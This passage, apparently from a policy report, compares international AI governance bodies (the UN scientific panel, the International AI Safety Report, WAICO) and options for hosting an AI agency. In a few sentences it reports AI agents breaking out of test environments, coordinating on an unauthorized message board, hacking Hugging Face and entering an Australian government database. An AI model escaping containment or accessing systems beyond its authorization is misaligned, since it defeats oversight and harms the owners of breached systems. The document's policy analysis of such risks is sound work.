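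At the same meeting, Guterres announced a pledge on child safety, a network for training and exchange, a Global Fund for AI and an initiative on the environmental effects of AI. These came from the Secretary-General rather than a vote by governments, so how much they achieve will depend on who joins and pays. They also show how quickly one UN body leads to others. Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026. The panel's advocates regard the choice of his successor as critical because the next Secretary-General will run the office that supports the panel and recommend its next members.

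In September 2026 the panel published a thematic brief on AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), the brief described how a swarm of agents built by the American company OpenAI had broken out of its test environments in July, coordinated through an unauthorized message board and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The brief appeared about two months after the incident, while the IPCC usually takes five to seven years to complete a full assessment. A short brief is much easier to write, but this one shows that a panel inside the UN can respond to events while governments are still discussing them.

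On 23 September, the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety of the most advanced AI. The panel's brief was available by then. In that month's General Assembly debate, 128 of the 194 speakers mentioned AI, compared with five speakers four years earlier. It is too early to know whether the panel's work has changed what any government does.

### Why governments do not approve the panel's text

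The AI panel's members are scientists and other experts. Governments do not edit what the panel writes, although they approve the climate panel's summaries. Under the resolution, the AI panel's findings should be relevant to policy but not prescribe it.

Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) had advised against this in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*. They argued that one process could not be fast, rigorous and acceptable to every government at once, and recommended two reports. The UN would produce one covering many AI issues over several years, with governments closely involved, as they are in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. A separate group of independent scientists would write a yearly report on only the risks of advanced AI. They warned that if the UN also left its report to scientists, it might dilute the findings on risk and still lose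 the political support that only governments' participation brings.

The February 2026 vote partly bears out the warning about political support. The United States rejected the experts before they had written anything, and a government can more easily ignore a text it had no part in. The speed of the September brief supports the opposite view. Nearly 200 governments could not have approved such a text in two months, and the United States would presumably have contested any account of an American company's failure. The panel has also begun to cover the field that the researchers had reserved for the separate report.

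By Johnson's measures, the panel is fairly well insulated from government control. Its seats belong to independent experts, no government can veto its findings, and its money comes through the UN rather than directly from one country. Johnson would expect this of a body that UN staff helped to design. But governments may also have accepted weak control because the panel can only give advice. Busby raised the same objection to the climate panel example.

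### The International AI Safety Report

The separate scientific report that Pouget and colleagues had in mind already existed. The British government commissioned it at a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, became its chair. Britain pays for the report's secretariat, which it supplied from its own AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute.

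Bengio's team published an interim version in May 2024, about six months after the summit. The first full edition followed in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The report summarizes research on what general-purpose AI can do, the risks it poses, and ways to test AI systems and reduce those risks.

The team could work this fast because it needed little agreement from governments. Britain alone set the procedures and gave the chair full control over the text. Thirty countries, the European Union and the UN named representatives to an advisory panel, which could comment and record dissent but could not block anything. The Irish representative objected that the interim report was too negative in tone.

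The same arrangement limits the report's standing. Only a few dozen countries took part, most of them rich. The writers could use only published sources, although companies keep much of the latest evidence to themselves. The report also leaves out AI's benefits, which many governments care about as much as its risks, and older technology such as facial recognition.

Britain first gave the report a one-year mandate. Pouget and colleagues wanted a permanent host for it and identified three candidates, each with a weakness. The network of national AI safety institutes was the natural successor, but its future was uncertain. The OECD had done similar work well but had a restricted membership. The International Science Council, a non-governmental body that represents scientific organizations, was less politically contentious but had less secure funding. They added that Britain might have to continue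 as host until a replacement was ready, and it has done so.

The report therefore depends more on its host than any OECD or UN body does. If Britain loses interest, it can withdraw its support without a vote by a council of members or the end of a treaty. But Britain cannot easily use this position to change the report's conclusions, because the report's value lies in its reputation for independence and the chair could resign in public.

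### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China chose to create a new AI organization by treaty. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at an AI conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where the organization will have its seat. According to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the agreement establishes an independent intergovernmental organization that follows the purposes of the UN Charter.

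More countries joined within weeks. Fudan University (2026) reports that representatives of Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania signed on 31 July. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists 37 members in early August: 16 in Asia (counting Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe.

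SESEC reports a Chinese estimate that these countries have nearly half of the world's population. Their populations add up to about 3.3 billion, which is closer to two-fifths, and China accounts for more than 40 percent of that total. None of the countries is an OECD member. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to both this organization and the Global Partnership on AI.

China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, announced that China was the first country to ratify and that 38 countries were now founding members. Yicai's *中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026) quotes him as saying that China would keep working to get the organization running. With only one ratification, the agreement is almost certainly not yet in force. The organization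 has a signed charter, a chosen city and a list of members, but it had not begun work more than 15 months after Li's speech.

A council of members will make decisions, and a secretariat will carry them out. The council can admit observers and create subsidiary bodies. According to SESEC, the organization will train people and widen access to AI in developing countries, match countries that need AI technology with those that can supply it, and support the UN's work on AI. Its leadership was still undecided in August.

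These tasks are much more modest than a treaty would allow. Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), which the Chinese legal scholar Jianyun Huang wrote shortly after the signing, argues for a world AI organization with binding safety standards, compliance monitoring, and a fund and shared computing power for poorer countries. By SESEC's account, the agreement's members accepted nothing like the binding standards or the monitoring. The agreement commits them to respecting national sovereignty, which makes inspections or binding standards unlikely unless they later agree on something new.

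The organization has no parent, but its supporters have tied it to the UN. Guterres attended the ceremony, and in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) he calls the organization a "natural development" of an AI governance initiative that President Xi Jinping launched in 2023. His diplomatic support does not give the UN any say over the new body's council or staff.

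### Speed, powers and dependence

The table compares the four bodies on the questions that came up in earlier cases. The same resolution created the Global Dialogue and the UN panel, and the same office supports both.

| Feature | Global Partnership on AI | UN scientific panel | International AI Safety Report | World AI Cooperation Organization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founding act | Joint statement of 15 founding members | General Assembly resolution | British commission, with other governments' support | Treaty, still being ratified |
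| Host | OECD for the secretariat, with centres in Montreal and Paris until the merger | UN Secretariat | British government | None, with a seat in Shanghai |
| Who pays | Canada, France and voluntary contributions, then the OECD budget and voluntary funds | UN budget and voluntary contributions | Britain | Not yet operating |
| Who decides | Member governments, with two countries running the work until 2024 | Experts, whom the General Assembly appoints | The chair | A council of members |
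| Time to create | 18 months from announcement to launch | 11 months from agreement in principle to resolution, and 10 more to a first report | 6 months from commission to interim report | Nearly 12 months from proposal to signature |
| Power over governments | None | None | None | None beyond what the treaty asks of its members |

Founding the UN panel by resolution was not much quicker than founding China's organization by treaty. The General Assembly took eleven months to turn an agreement in principle into a resolution, and China took just under twelve to turn a proposal into a signed treaty. China negotiated mainly with governments that already liked the idea, while the UN had to satisfy all its members. The legal difference showed afterwards, since the UN panel could begin as soon as the Assembly had appointed its members, whereas China's organization has to wait for national ratifications.

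Having a host sped up these AI bodies less than it had the International Energy Agency. The UN panel used existing staff and offices, but it could not start without its experts, and choosing them took almost six months. The Global Partnership on AI had a host from its first day but still lost years to arguments over money and purpose. A host can spare a new body the work of setting up an administration, but the members still have to agree on what the body should do.

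The safety report was the fastest, but it did not require governments to agree on common rules, the step that takes them longest. It is therefore weak evidence for any plan that needs many governments' consent. It is better evidence that a small team of scientists with a clear task and a willing sponsor can write a serious assessment in half a year.

All four bodies are weak, only partly because of their legal form. A resolution could not have given the UN panel the right to inspect an AI company, but the founders of the World AI Cooperation Organization could have written any powers they liked into their treaty, and they chose training and cooperation. Like the safety report, the UN panel has no authority over the companies it describes. Its brief on the July incident could inform the Security Council, but only governments could act on it.

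Each body also depends on a different organization. The OECD took over the Global Partnership on AI completely within four years, and the partnership's members accepted this because they had never given it enough money. The UN panel has no legal personality, staff or premises of its own, and the General Assembly could end it by a majority vote. But its experts have three-year terms, so neither a new Secretary-General nor an unfriendly government can quickly replace them.

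China's organization will be the most independent of the four in law, but in practice it will depend heavily on China, which proposed it, hosts it and has by far the largest AI industry among its members. SESEC leaves open whether the members will develop rules together or in effect adopt Chinese standards. The council's voting rules and the sources of its budget will matter a good deal, as they did for the energy agency.

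## Whether an AI agency could be started inside an existing organization

The AI bodies that governments have founded so far write reports, train people or hold meetings. In 2026 the UN Secretary-General, several governments and OpenAI asked for more, including shared reports of incidents, common tests for the most advanced models and, in some proposals, a way to slow AI development. An existing organization could start some of this work with a vote, but part of it needs a treaty whichever organization does it.

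### The legal act each job needs

An international AI agency might assess the science, write standards, share incident reports, test models, or verify that countries comply with binding limits. A resolution by an existing organization is enough to create the agency as long as governments and companies take part willingly.

| Job | Can a resolution create it? | What would require a treaty |
|---|---|---|
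| Scientific assessment | Yes | Nothing |
| Standards | Yes, if governments may ignore them | A duty to apply the standards |
| Incident exchange | Yes, if reporting is voluntary | A duty to report |
| Model evaluation | Yes, if developers agree to the tests | A right of access to models and laboratories |
| Verification of binding limits | No, except by the Security Council | The limits themselves and a right to inspect |

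Under a General Assembly resolution, the UN's scientific panel already assesses AI research. Standards can be set without governments. In 2023 two non-governmental bodies, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, published a standard on how organizations should manage AI.

Who writes a standard matters in trade disputes, however. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, a government that follows an international standard has a strong defence if another country challenges its rules. But the agreement recognizes only standards from bodies that all WTO members can join. In 2012 the WTO's appeal judges refused to treat a standard for dolphin-safe tuna as international, because countries could join the body behind it only by invitation. An OECD standard for AI would probably be rejected for the same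 reason. A standard from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, would be more likely to qualify. The agreement covers only goods, though, and many AI models are provided as online services.

AI incidents already cross borders. According to the Center on International Cooperation, Australia's prime minister disclosed on 23 September 2026 that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. No treaty obliges one government to warn another about such an incident. An office created by resolution could collect reports, but governments and companies would be free to withhold the worst ones.

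A treaty on reporting can be negotiated quickly. After the explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing for two days, until Swedish monitors had picked up the radiation. Governments then negotiated a treaty on early notification of accidents through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes civilian nuclear power and checks that countries do not divert it to weapons. They adopted the treaty that September, and it entered into force in October. It was easy to accept because it requires countries to share information but gives nobody a right to inspect them. In 1990 the IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced a seven-level scale for the severity of nuclear events, without a treaty.

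Model evaluation can begin with voluntary agreements. Under such agreements, OpenAI and Anthropic have let American and British government institutes test models before release since 2024. Compulsory access depends on domestic or European law. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, lets the European Commission demand access to general-purpose models that companies offer in Europe. An international agency could compel access only if the developers' own governments gave it that power.

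Binding limits on AI would be the hardest task for an agency started inside an existing organization. Suppose that governments agreed to prohibit training models above some level of capability until developers had shown that they could control them. Each government would want proof that the others were complying, so inspectors would have to enter data centres, count chips or examine records of training runs. The General Assembly cannot give inspectors the right to do this, and any permanent member could veto a Security Council resolution imposing it.

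### What governments and companies asked for

The advisory group that António Guterres appointed in 2023 decided not to recommend an international AI agency yet in its final report of September 2024. It preferred a small AI office in the UN Secretariat that would draw on existing agencies. It said governments might need an institution with powers to monitor, verify and enforce if the risks became more serious and more concentrated.

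Huw Roberts, Emmie Hine, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi argued in *International Affairs* in 2024 that an ambitious new AI body was unrealistic because of rivalry between states and the poor condition of many international institutions. They thought governments would do better to strengthen and coordinate existing organizations.

By late 2026 Guterres was asking for more than his advisers had. At a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November, he urged governments to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. The next day he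 told the Security Council that companies should answer for their AI systems as the makers of aircraft and medicines do. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he also wanted governments to use the new UN panel and the Global Dialogue for this work. A year is ambitious, since governments took eleven months to settle the details of that panel, which has no authority over governments or companies.

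Participants at the Barbados summit also wanted regional pools of computer chips so that poorer countries could build and test AI themselves. An agency that offered this might attract many more members than one that only imposed rules. A resolution could create such an agency, but the chips would still need funding.

The United States has opposed any international body with authority over AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that his government would "totally reject" centralized control by international bodies, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. He also said that talks between countries must not "drift toward global governance," according to the Center on International Cooperation. Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, an under-secretary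 of state, repeated this opposition in June 2026 and recommended partnerships among free-market economies instead.

But the same government was willing to talk to China about AI incidents. *OpenAI proposes AI standards after U.S., China talks* (Curi, 2026) reports that a few days before that meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed a dialogue in which each country would notify the other when an AI incident became a national security risk. Despite American opposition, then, governments could still exchange information, and perhaps set up a small office to help them do it.

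China's ambassador, Fu Cong, took the opposite position at the September meeting. Xinhua reports that he wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, developing countries to have a larger voice, and governments to agree early on a global framework. He criticized exclusive "small circles" in technology that force countries to take sides, and invited more governments to join the new organization in Shanghai. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) also describes China as open to international oversight within the UN. Because the United States opposes such oversight, China has not had to show how much it would accept. In Xinhua's account, Fu did not offer foreign inspectors access to Chinese laboratories.

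According to Xinhua, Russia's deputy ambassador wanted each state to decide for itself how people keep control of AI, and wanted any dialogue to proceed by consensus. France, which chaired the meeting, asked for common rules and oversight within the UN. The United States and Russia both oppose international control, so the Security Council is very unlikely to impose inspections.

In May OpenAI backed a governance body that the United States would lead and China would join, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026). In June Altman and Pachocki (2026), the company's chief executive and chief scientist, wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that there should ultimately be an international organization to help coordinate the leading AI projects. One of its goals would be to let the world act together, "including slowing frontier development when needed."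 In July Altman called for "a US-led international forum" that would set standards, analyse risks and share the technology with countries and companies that follow its rules, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

OpenAI's more modest *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September, proposes technical standards for the most advanced models, including ways to measure how far AI systems are automating AI research and common severity levels for incidents. According to *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (Constantin, 2026), the work would run through the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and build on government AI safety institutes in ten other countries. OpenAI ruled out licences and compulsory review before release, and each government would decide whether to write the standards into law.

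Governments could start on the September plan without a treaty or a new agency. But the plan would not be enough to achieve the slowdown that Altman and Pachocki described, because few companies or countries will slow down without evidence that their rivals are doing the same. OpenAI has an obvious interest in standards without licences, since the standards would apply to it. Still, its support for slowing down goes beyond what the American government has accepted.

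OpenAI compares its plan with aviation and financial stability, where countries share technical standards and keep their own authority. Aviation standards rest on a 1944 treaty that requires governments to apply each standard or give notice that they do not, whereas the Financial Stability Board has no treaty and its members apply its standards voluntarily.

Britain wants to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of the largest economies, to seek an international agreement on AI. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Andy Burnham calls for nations to agree that people must always keep control of AI. His proposed "Manchester Compact" would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The government is putting this agreement ahead of a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises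 international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

The G20 has no charter or permanent staff, so it cannot host an agency. But its leaders launched the Financial Stability Board with another organization as host, and they could do the same for AI. The British plan has an advantage over using the OECD because the United States and China both belong to the G20, while China is not an OECD member. The plan would also need the consent of both countries, and the United States could accept a statement of principles but refuse an office to carry it out.

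### Four possible hosts

| Feature | UN Secretariat | OECD | IAEA | ITU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and Chinese membership | Both | United States only | Both | Both |
| Voting rule | One vote per country in the General Assembly, simple majority, two-thirds on the budget | Agreement of all 38 members, but an abstention does not block | One vote per country, usually by majority, two-thirds on the budget | One vote per country, usually by majority |
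| Mandate | Almost any international problem | Economic policy, including AI | Civilian nuclear energy and safeguards against its military use | Telecommunications and digital networks |
| Technical staff | A small digital office | AI policy analysts and statisticians | Nuclear engineers and inspectors | Telecommunications engineers |
| Protection of secrets | Rules for confidential papers, little experience with company secrets | Experience with confidential economic data | Decades of handling industrial and nuclear secrets | Little need so far, because its main product is published standards |
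| Pay | UN scale | Its own scale, broadly similar | UN scale | UN scale |

The UN Secretariat is the only one of the four whose parent could give an AI agency almost any subject without stretching its mandate. But it is short of money and technical staff, and it faces American hostility. The OECD has the most experience with AI policy, and its members include most of the countries with strong AI safety institutes. China is not a member, so the OECD is a poor choice for anything that depends on both China and the United States.

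The IAEA would be a difficult host for an AI agency, though people often propose an "IAEA for AI". Its statute covers atomic energy, and the International Court of Justice held in the WHO case that a specialized agency must keep to its own field. Amending the statute takes two-thirds of the votes at the IAEA's general conference and then ratification by two-thirds of members. A 1999 amendment to enlarge the IAEA's board has still not entered into force.

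The IAEA is more useful as a model, although its admirers overstate its record. Its inspectors enter a country under an agreement with that country, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires of members without nuclear weapons. The United States and China, as recognized nuclear powers, have only voluntary agreements, and the IAEA inspects few of their sites. A treaty on advanced AI would have to make inspection compulsory for both countries, which the nuclear treaties never did.

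The ITU has worked with companies on technical standards for decades, and companies can join it alongside governments, but it would be a politically difficult host for an AI agency. At a conference in Dubai in 2012, 89 governments signed a revised telecommunications treaty, while the United States and more than 50 others did not, many because they feared it would lead to government control of the internet. An American government that rejects global governance of AI would probably be similarly suspicious of the ITU.

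Protecting secrets matters most in evaluation and verification. A tester who can examine a model closely might learn how to copy it, and a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, fit on a portable drive. The IAEA's statute forbids its staff to disclose industrial secrets, and a country can reject an inspector it does not trust. Rules are not always enough. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN commission inspecting Iraq's weapons to eavesdrop on Iraqi leaders. Chinese officials would remember this if the host organization asked to put American testers in a Chinese laboratory, and American officials would have the same worry about Chinese testers.

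None of the hosts pays enough to compete for AI researchers. A senior specialist on the UN scale takes home less than about $250,000 a year in New York or Geneva, free of most taxes. Leading AI companies pay experienced researchers several times as much. An agency could ask governments for an exception to the pay scale, but the host's other staff would resent it. It would probably rely on people who want to spend a few years in public service, as the energy agency did when it borrowed officials from governments.

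### Why the safety institutes cannot be a parent

The best public testers of AI models work in national institutes. Britain founded the first in 2023, and it has hired researchers from AI companies. In 2024 several governments formed a network of these institutes, which has run joint tests to see whether different teams get the same results from the same model. OpenAI's September proposal lists institutes in Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea, as well as the American centre, but none in China.

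The network has no founding treaty, assembly or legal personality. Each institute belongs to its own government, and its staff answer to national ministers. If the institutes' directors voted to create an agency, the vote would have no legal effect, and the new body could not rely on it to sign a lease, employ anyone or claim immunity. The network could draft a plan, but governments or an organization with legal personality would have to adopt it.

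It could still supply what the four hosts lack. An institute can lend staff to an international body for two or three years while continuing to pay them, so the host's pay scale doesn't apply. It can also run tests in its own secure offices and send the agency only the results, so a company's secrets stay in one country. But the agency would depend on the institutes' governments. If the United States withdrew its testers, the agency would lose those closest to most of the leading companies.

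### An OECD agency on the energy model

Suppose a group of OECD governments wants an agency to exchange incident reports and evaluate AI models, and sets it up the way the International Energy Agency was set up. The group would need a decision of the OECD Council to create the agency, and a separate agreement setting out its members' duties.

The Council could create the agency only if every one of the OECD's 38 members agreed or abstained. It was able to create the energy agency because France abstained, and the United States would have to do at least the same for an AI agency. The United States might abstain if the agency had no authority over American companies. It might even support the agency, as it supported making the OECD the home of the Global Partnership on AI in 2020, if it thought the agency would set standards for the West and isolate China.

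The willing governments would then sign an agreement, which could include binding obligations. Each might promise to report serious incidents within a few days, and to pass a law requiring developers on its territory to let the agency test their models. Governments could apply the agreement provisionally while their parliaments considered it, so incident reports could begin within months. Compulsory tests would start later, because a new legal duty on companies usually requires legislation.

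The members would also have to divide the votes. The energy agency gave each member three basic votes and shared out another 100 by oil consumption. The nearest equivalent for AI would be computing capacity. If the agency had 20 members and the United States owned three-quarters of their combined capacity, it would have 3 + 75 = 78 of the 160 votes. At the energy agency's 60 percent threshold, an ordinary decision would need 96 votes. The United States could not pass a decision alone, but it could block any decision because the other 19 members would have only 82 votes. To prevent this, the founders would have to cap its extra votes at 61, which would leave the others exactly 96. An American government that already distrusts the agency would be unlikely to accept such a cap.

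Staffing the new agency would be relatively easy if its founders moved the OECD's AI staff into it, as the International Energy Agency's founders did with the OECD's energy staff. Leaving them outside would repeat the mistake of the Global Partnership on AI, whose work overlapped with that of its better-funded host, the OECD.

China could not join an AI agency that used the energy agency's rules, which admit only OECD members. It could become an associate, as it did at the energy agency, but associates have no vote, and few governments would open their laboratories to an organization in which they could not vote. The founders could instead write special terms. The OECD hosts the secretariat of a global forum on tax transparency with more than 170 members, including China, and non-members of the OECD take part on an equal footing. China also belongs to the Financial Action Task Force, which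 works from the OECD's headquarters.

Those examples show that the OECD can serve a body that includes China, provided the founding texts allow it. The OECD's members would have to accept those terms from the start, or agree unanimously to change the decision later. China would also have to accept an organization that rich Western countries control, after telling the Security Council that it opposes exclusive groups of countries and wants the UN in charge. China would probably ask for a share of votes in line with its computing capacity, and the United States would probably refuse.

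An OECD agency that included the United States but not China could cover most of the leading Western developers and give their governments common severity levels and tests. It could not verify a worldwide limit, and a limit that bound only its own members might make them fear falling behind China. Without the United States, it would cover far fewer of the most advanced models, though it could still exchange reports about American products that fail in members' countries.

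### An agency by General Assembly resolution

If developing countries and some European ones proposed a UN agency for AI with the same jobs, a few governments would write a draft. The Assembly's president usually appoints two ambassadors to lead the negotiations. Finishing the text would take about a year if the process resembled that of the scientific panel.

The Assembly could create the agency even if the United States voted no, just as it appointed the members of the scientific panel. Supporters would not need to weaken their text to win US support, though they would probably still seek it because they want US companies to cooperate.

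Money would be harder to find. The Secretary-General would send a cost estimate to the Assembly's budget committee, where governments normally seek consensus, though a two-thirds majority could approve the spending against American wishes. But the United States owes 22 percent of the regular budget, and when it withholds money, the UN cannot spend all that the Assembly has approved. The agency could instead depend on voluntary contributions, perhaps from China, the Gulf states and European governments. China is already the second-largest contributor to the regular budget, at about 20 percent, and if it also became the agency's main donor, American companies would be even less likely to cooperate.

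After that, the Secretary-General could appoint a head and hire staff under the UN's existing rules, without waiting for any parliament to ratify anything. The agency could publish an incident scale, receive voluntary reports and coordinate standards. It could also test any model whose developer has released it for download, because it would not need permission.

An agency created by a UN resolution could not compel access to laboratories. A company in California answers to American law, which a UN resolution does not change. The agency could ask OpenAI to submit a model, and OpenAI might agree for the sake of its reputation. But if the company refused, the agency could do little more than record the refusal in its annual report. The same would be true of a Chinese company, even though China supports the UN's role. Any government could partly solve this problem by passing a law that required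 companies on its territory to cooperate. Such laws would help most in the countries where the leading laboratories are, but the American government is the least likely to pass one.

The Assembly could later convene negotiations on a treaty, and the agency's staff could prepare the drafts. The IAEA was founded by treaty. President Dwight Eisenhower proposed the IAEA to the General Assembly in December 1953, a conference at UN headquarters adopted its statute in October 1956, and it began work in 1957. Its inspections became compulsory for most countries only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty entered into force in 1970.

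### The case for starting inside an existing organization

The main appeal of starting an AI agency inside an existing organization is speed. A new treaty organization needs a headquarters agreement, immunities, staff rules and enough ratifications, while a host can provide most of these on the day of the vote. The International Energy Agency opened nine months after governments first met in Washington to discuss it, but the oil embargo had already convinced most of those governments that they needed one another. Disagreement delayed the UN panel and the Global Partnership on AI even though both had hosts. A serious AI accident might create the same urgency as the embargo or Chernobyl, and an organization that already had a draft agreement and a small staff could make better use of that moment than one that did not yet exist.

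Supporters also argue that existing staff know how to run an international body. National AI experts generally do not, and an agency staffed mainly by engineers could fail to pay its bills or get visas for its inspectors. But Johnson and Urpelainen argue for giving staff a large part in the design because staff know things about the subject that governments don't. Most knowledge of advanced AI is in companies and a few national institutes, so governments need a host's administrators more than its advice on AI, and have less reason to let UN or OECD staff write the rules.

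A body that doesn't need ratification can begin work while governments are still arguing about its powers. The clearest example is the preparatory commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which the treaty's signatories set up in 1996. The treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named countries have ratified it, and several of them, including the United States and China, have not. The commission has still built a network of more than 300 monitoring stations and laboratories, which detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests.

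The commission still cannot carry out on-site inspections, which depend on the treaty. Its stations can detect an explosion in another country, but nobody can detect the training of an AI model this way, so an AI agency without a treaty would probably learn less than the commission does. It could still use the time to develop tests, train inspectors and agree on how to protect secrets, all of which a treaty would need anyway.

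### The case against

A new body may inherit its parent's vetoes, and the OECD's would make it hard to add members or tasks later. The International Energy Agency avoided them in its daily work, but founders have to negotiate such an exception at the start with the governments that would lose a veto. Creating the agency through the UN General Assembly avoids the vetoes, but governments that voted against it would cooperate less.

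Critics also fear that a weak agency will stay weak and give governments an excuse to do nothing more. The best evidence for this is the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, which has no inspectors. Negotiations to add inspections collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. Since 2006, a unit of a few people in the UN's disarmament office has supported the treaty's members. The IAEA, by contrast, gained stronger powers, but only because governments agreed on another treaty that both superpowers wanted. Starting small therefore does little harm if governments later want a stronger agency, but it will not persuade them to create one.

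Another objection is that existing organizations would compete over the new agency. The OECD, the ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital office already work on AI, and each would want a part in it. When six agencies designed UNAIDS, they gave themselves seats and a continuing role. An AI agency with six sponsors might spend its first years dividing up the work. Founders can prevent some of this by moving the relevant staff into the new body, which is easier inside one organization than across several. A wholly separate agency would also face rivalry, because the older bodies would still be working on AI.

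The UN's budget crisis makes its Secretariat an especially risky place to start an AI agency. The General Assembly approved about $3.45 billion for the 2026 regular budget, some 7 percent less than the year before, and a new agency would compete for money with bodies that are cutting staff. Voluntary contributions could protect it, and AI may be one of the few subjects donors would pay for. But donors could then decide what the agency worked on, and a change of government in one large donor country could leave it without staff. Guaranteed funding for several years, which Brookings recommends for any new AI body, would reduce this risk.

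The strongest objection to starting an AI agency inside an existing organization is that advanced AI has become a security matter. Johnson found that governments keep international staff out of security matters and prefer to design organizations alone, and the talks between Bessent and He fit that pattern. If the United States and China can warn each other directly, they may see no need for an agency. But a bilateral channel leaves out all other countries, including those such as Australia whose systems foreign AI agents have already entered, and gives neither side an independent way to check what the other reports.

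Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that countries start with narrow agreements all of them can support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and build systems to evaluate and verify what advanced models can do. As a compromise, governments could negotiate such agreements themselves and ask an existing organization only for meeting rooms, translators and a place to keep the reports. The IAEA began in much this way, with about a dozen governments drafting its statute and the UN providing the conference where the rest adopted it.
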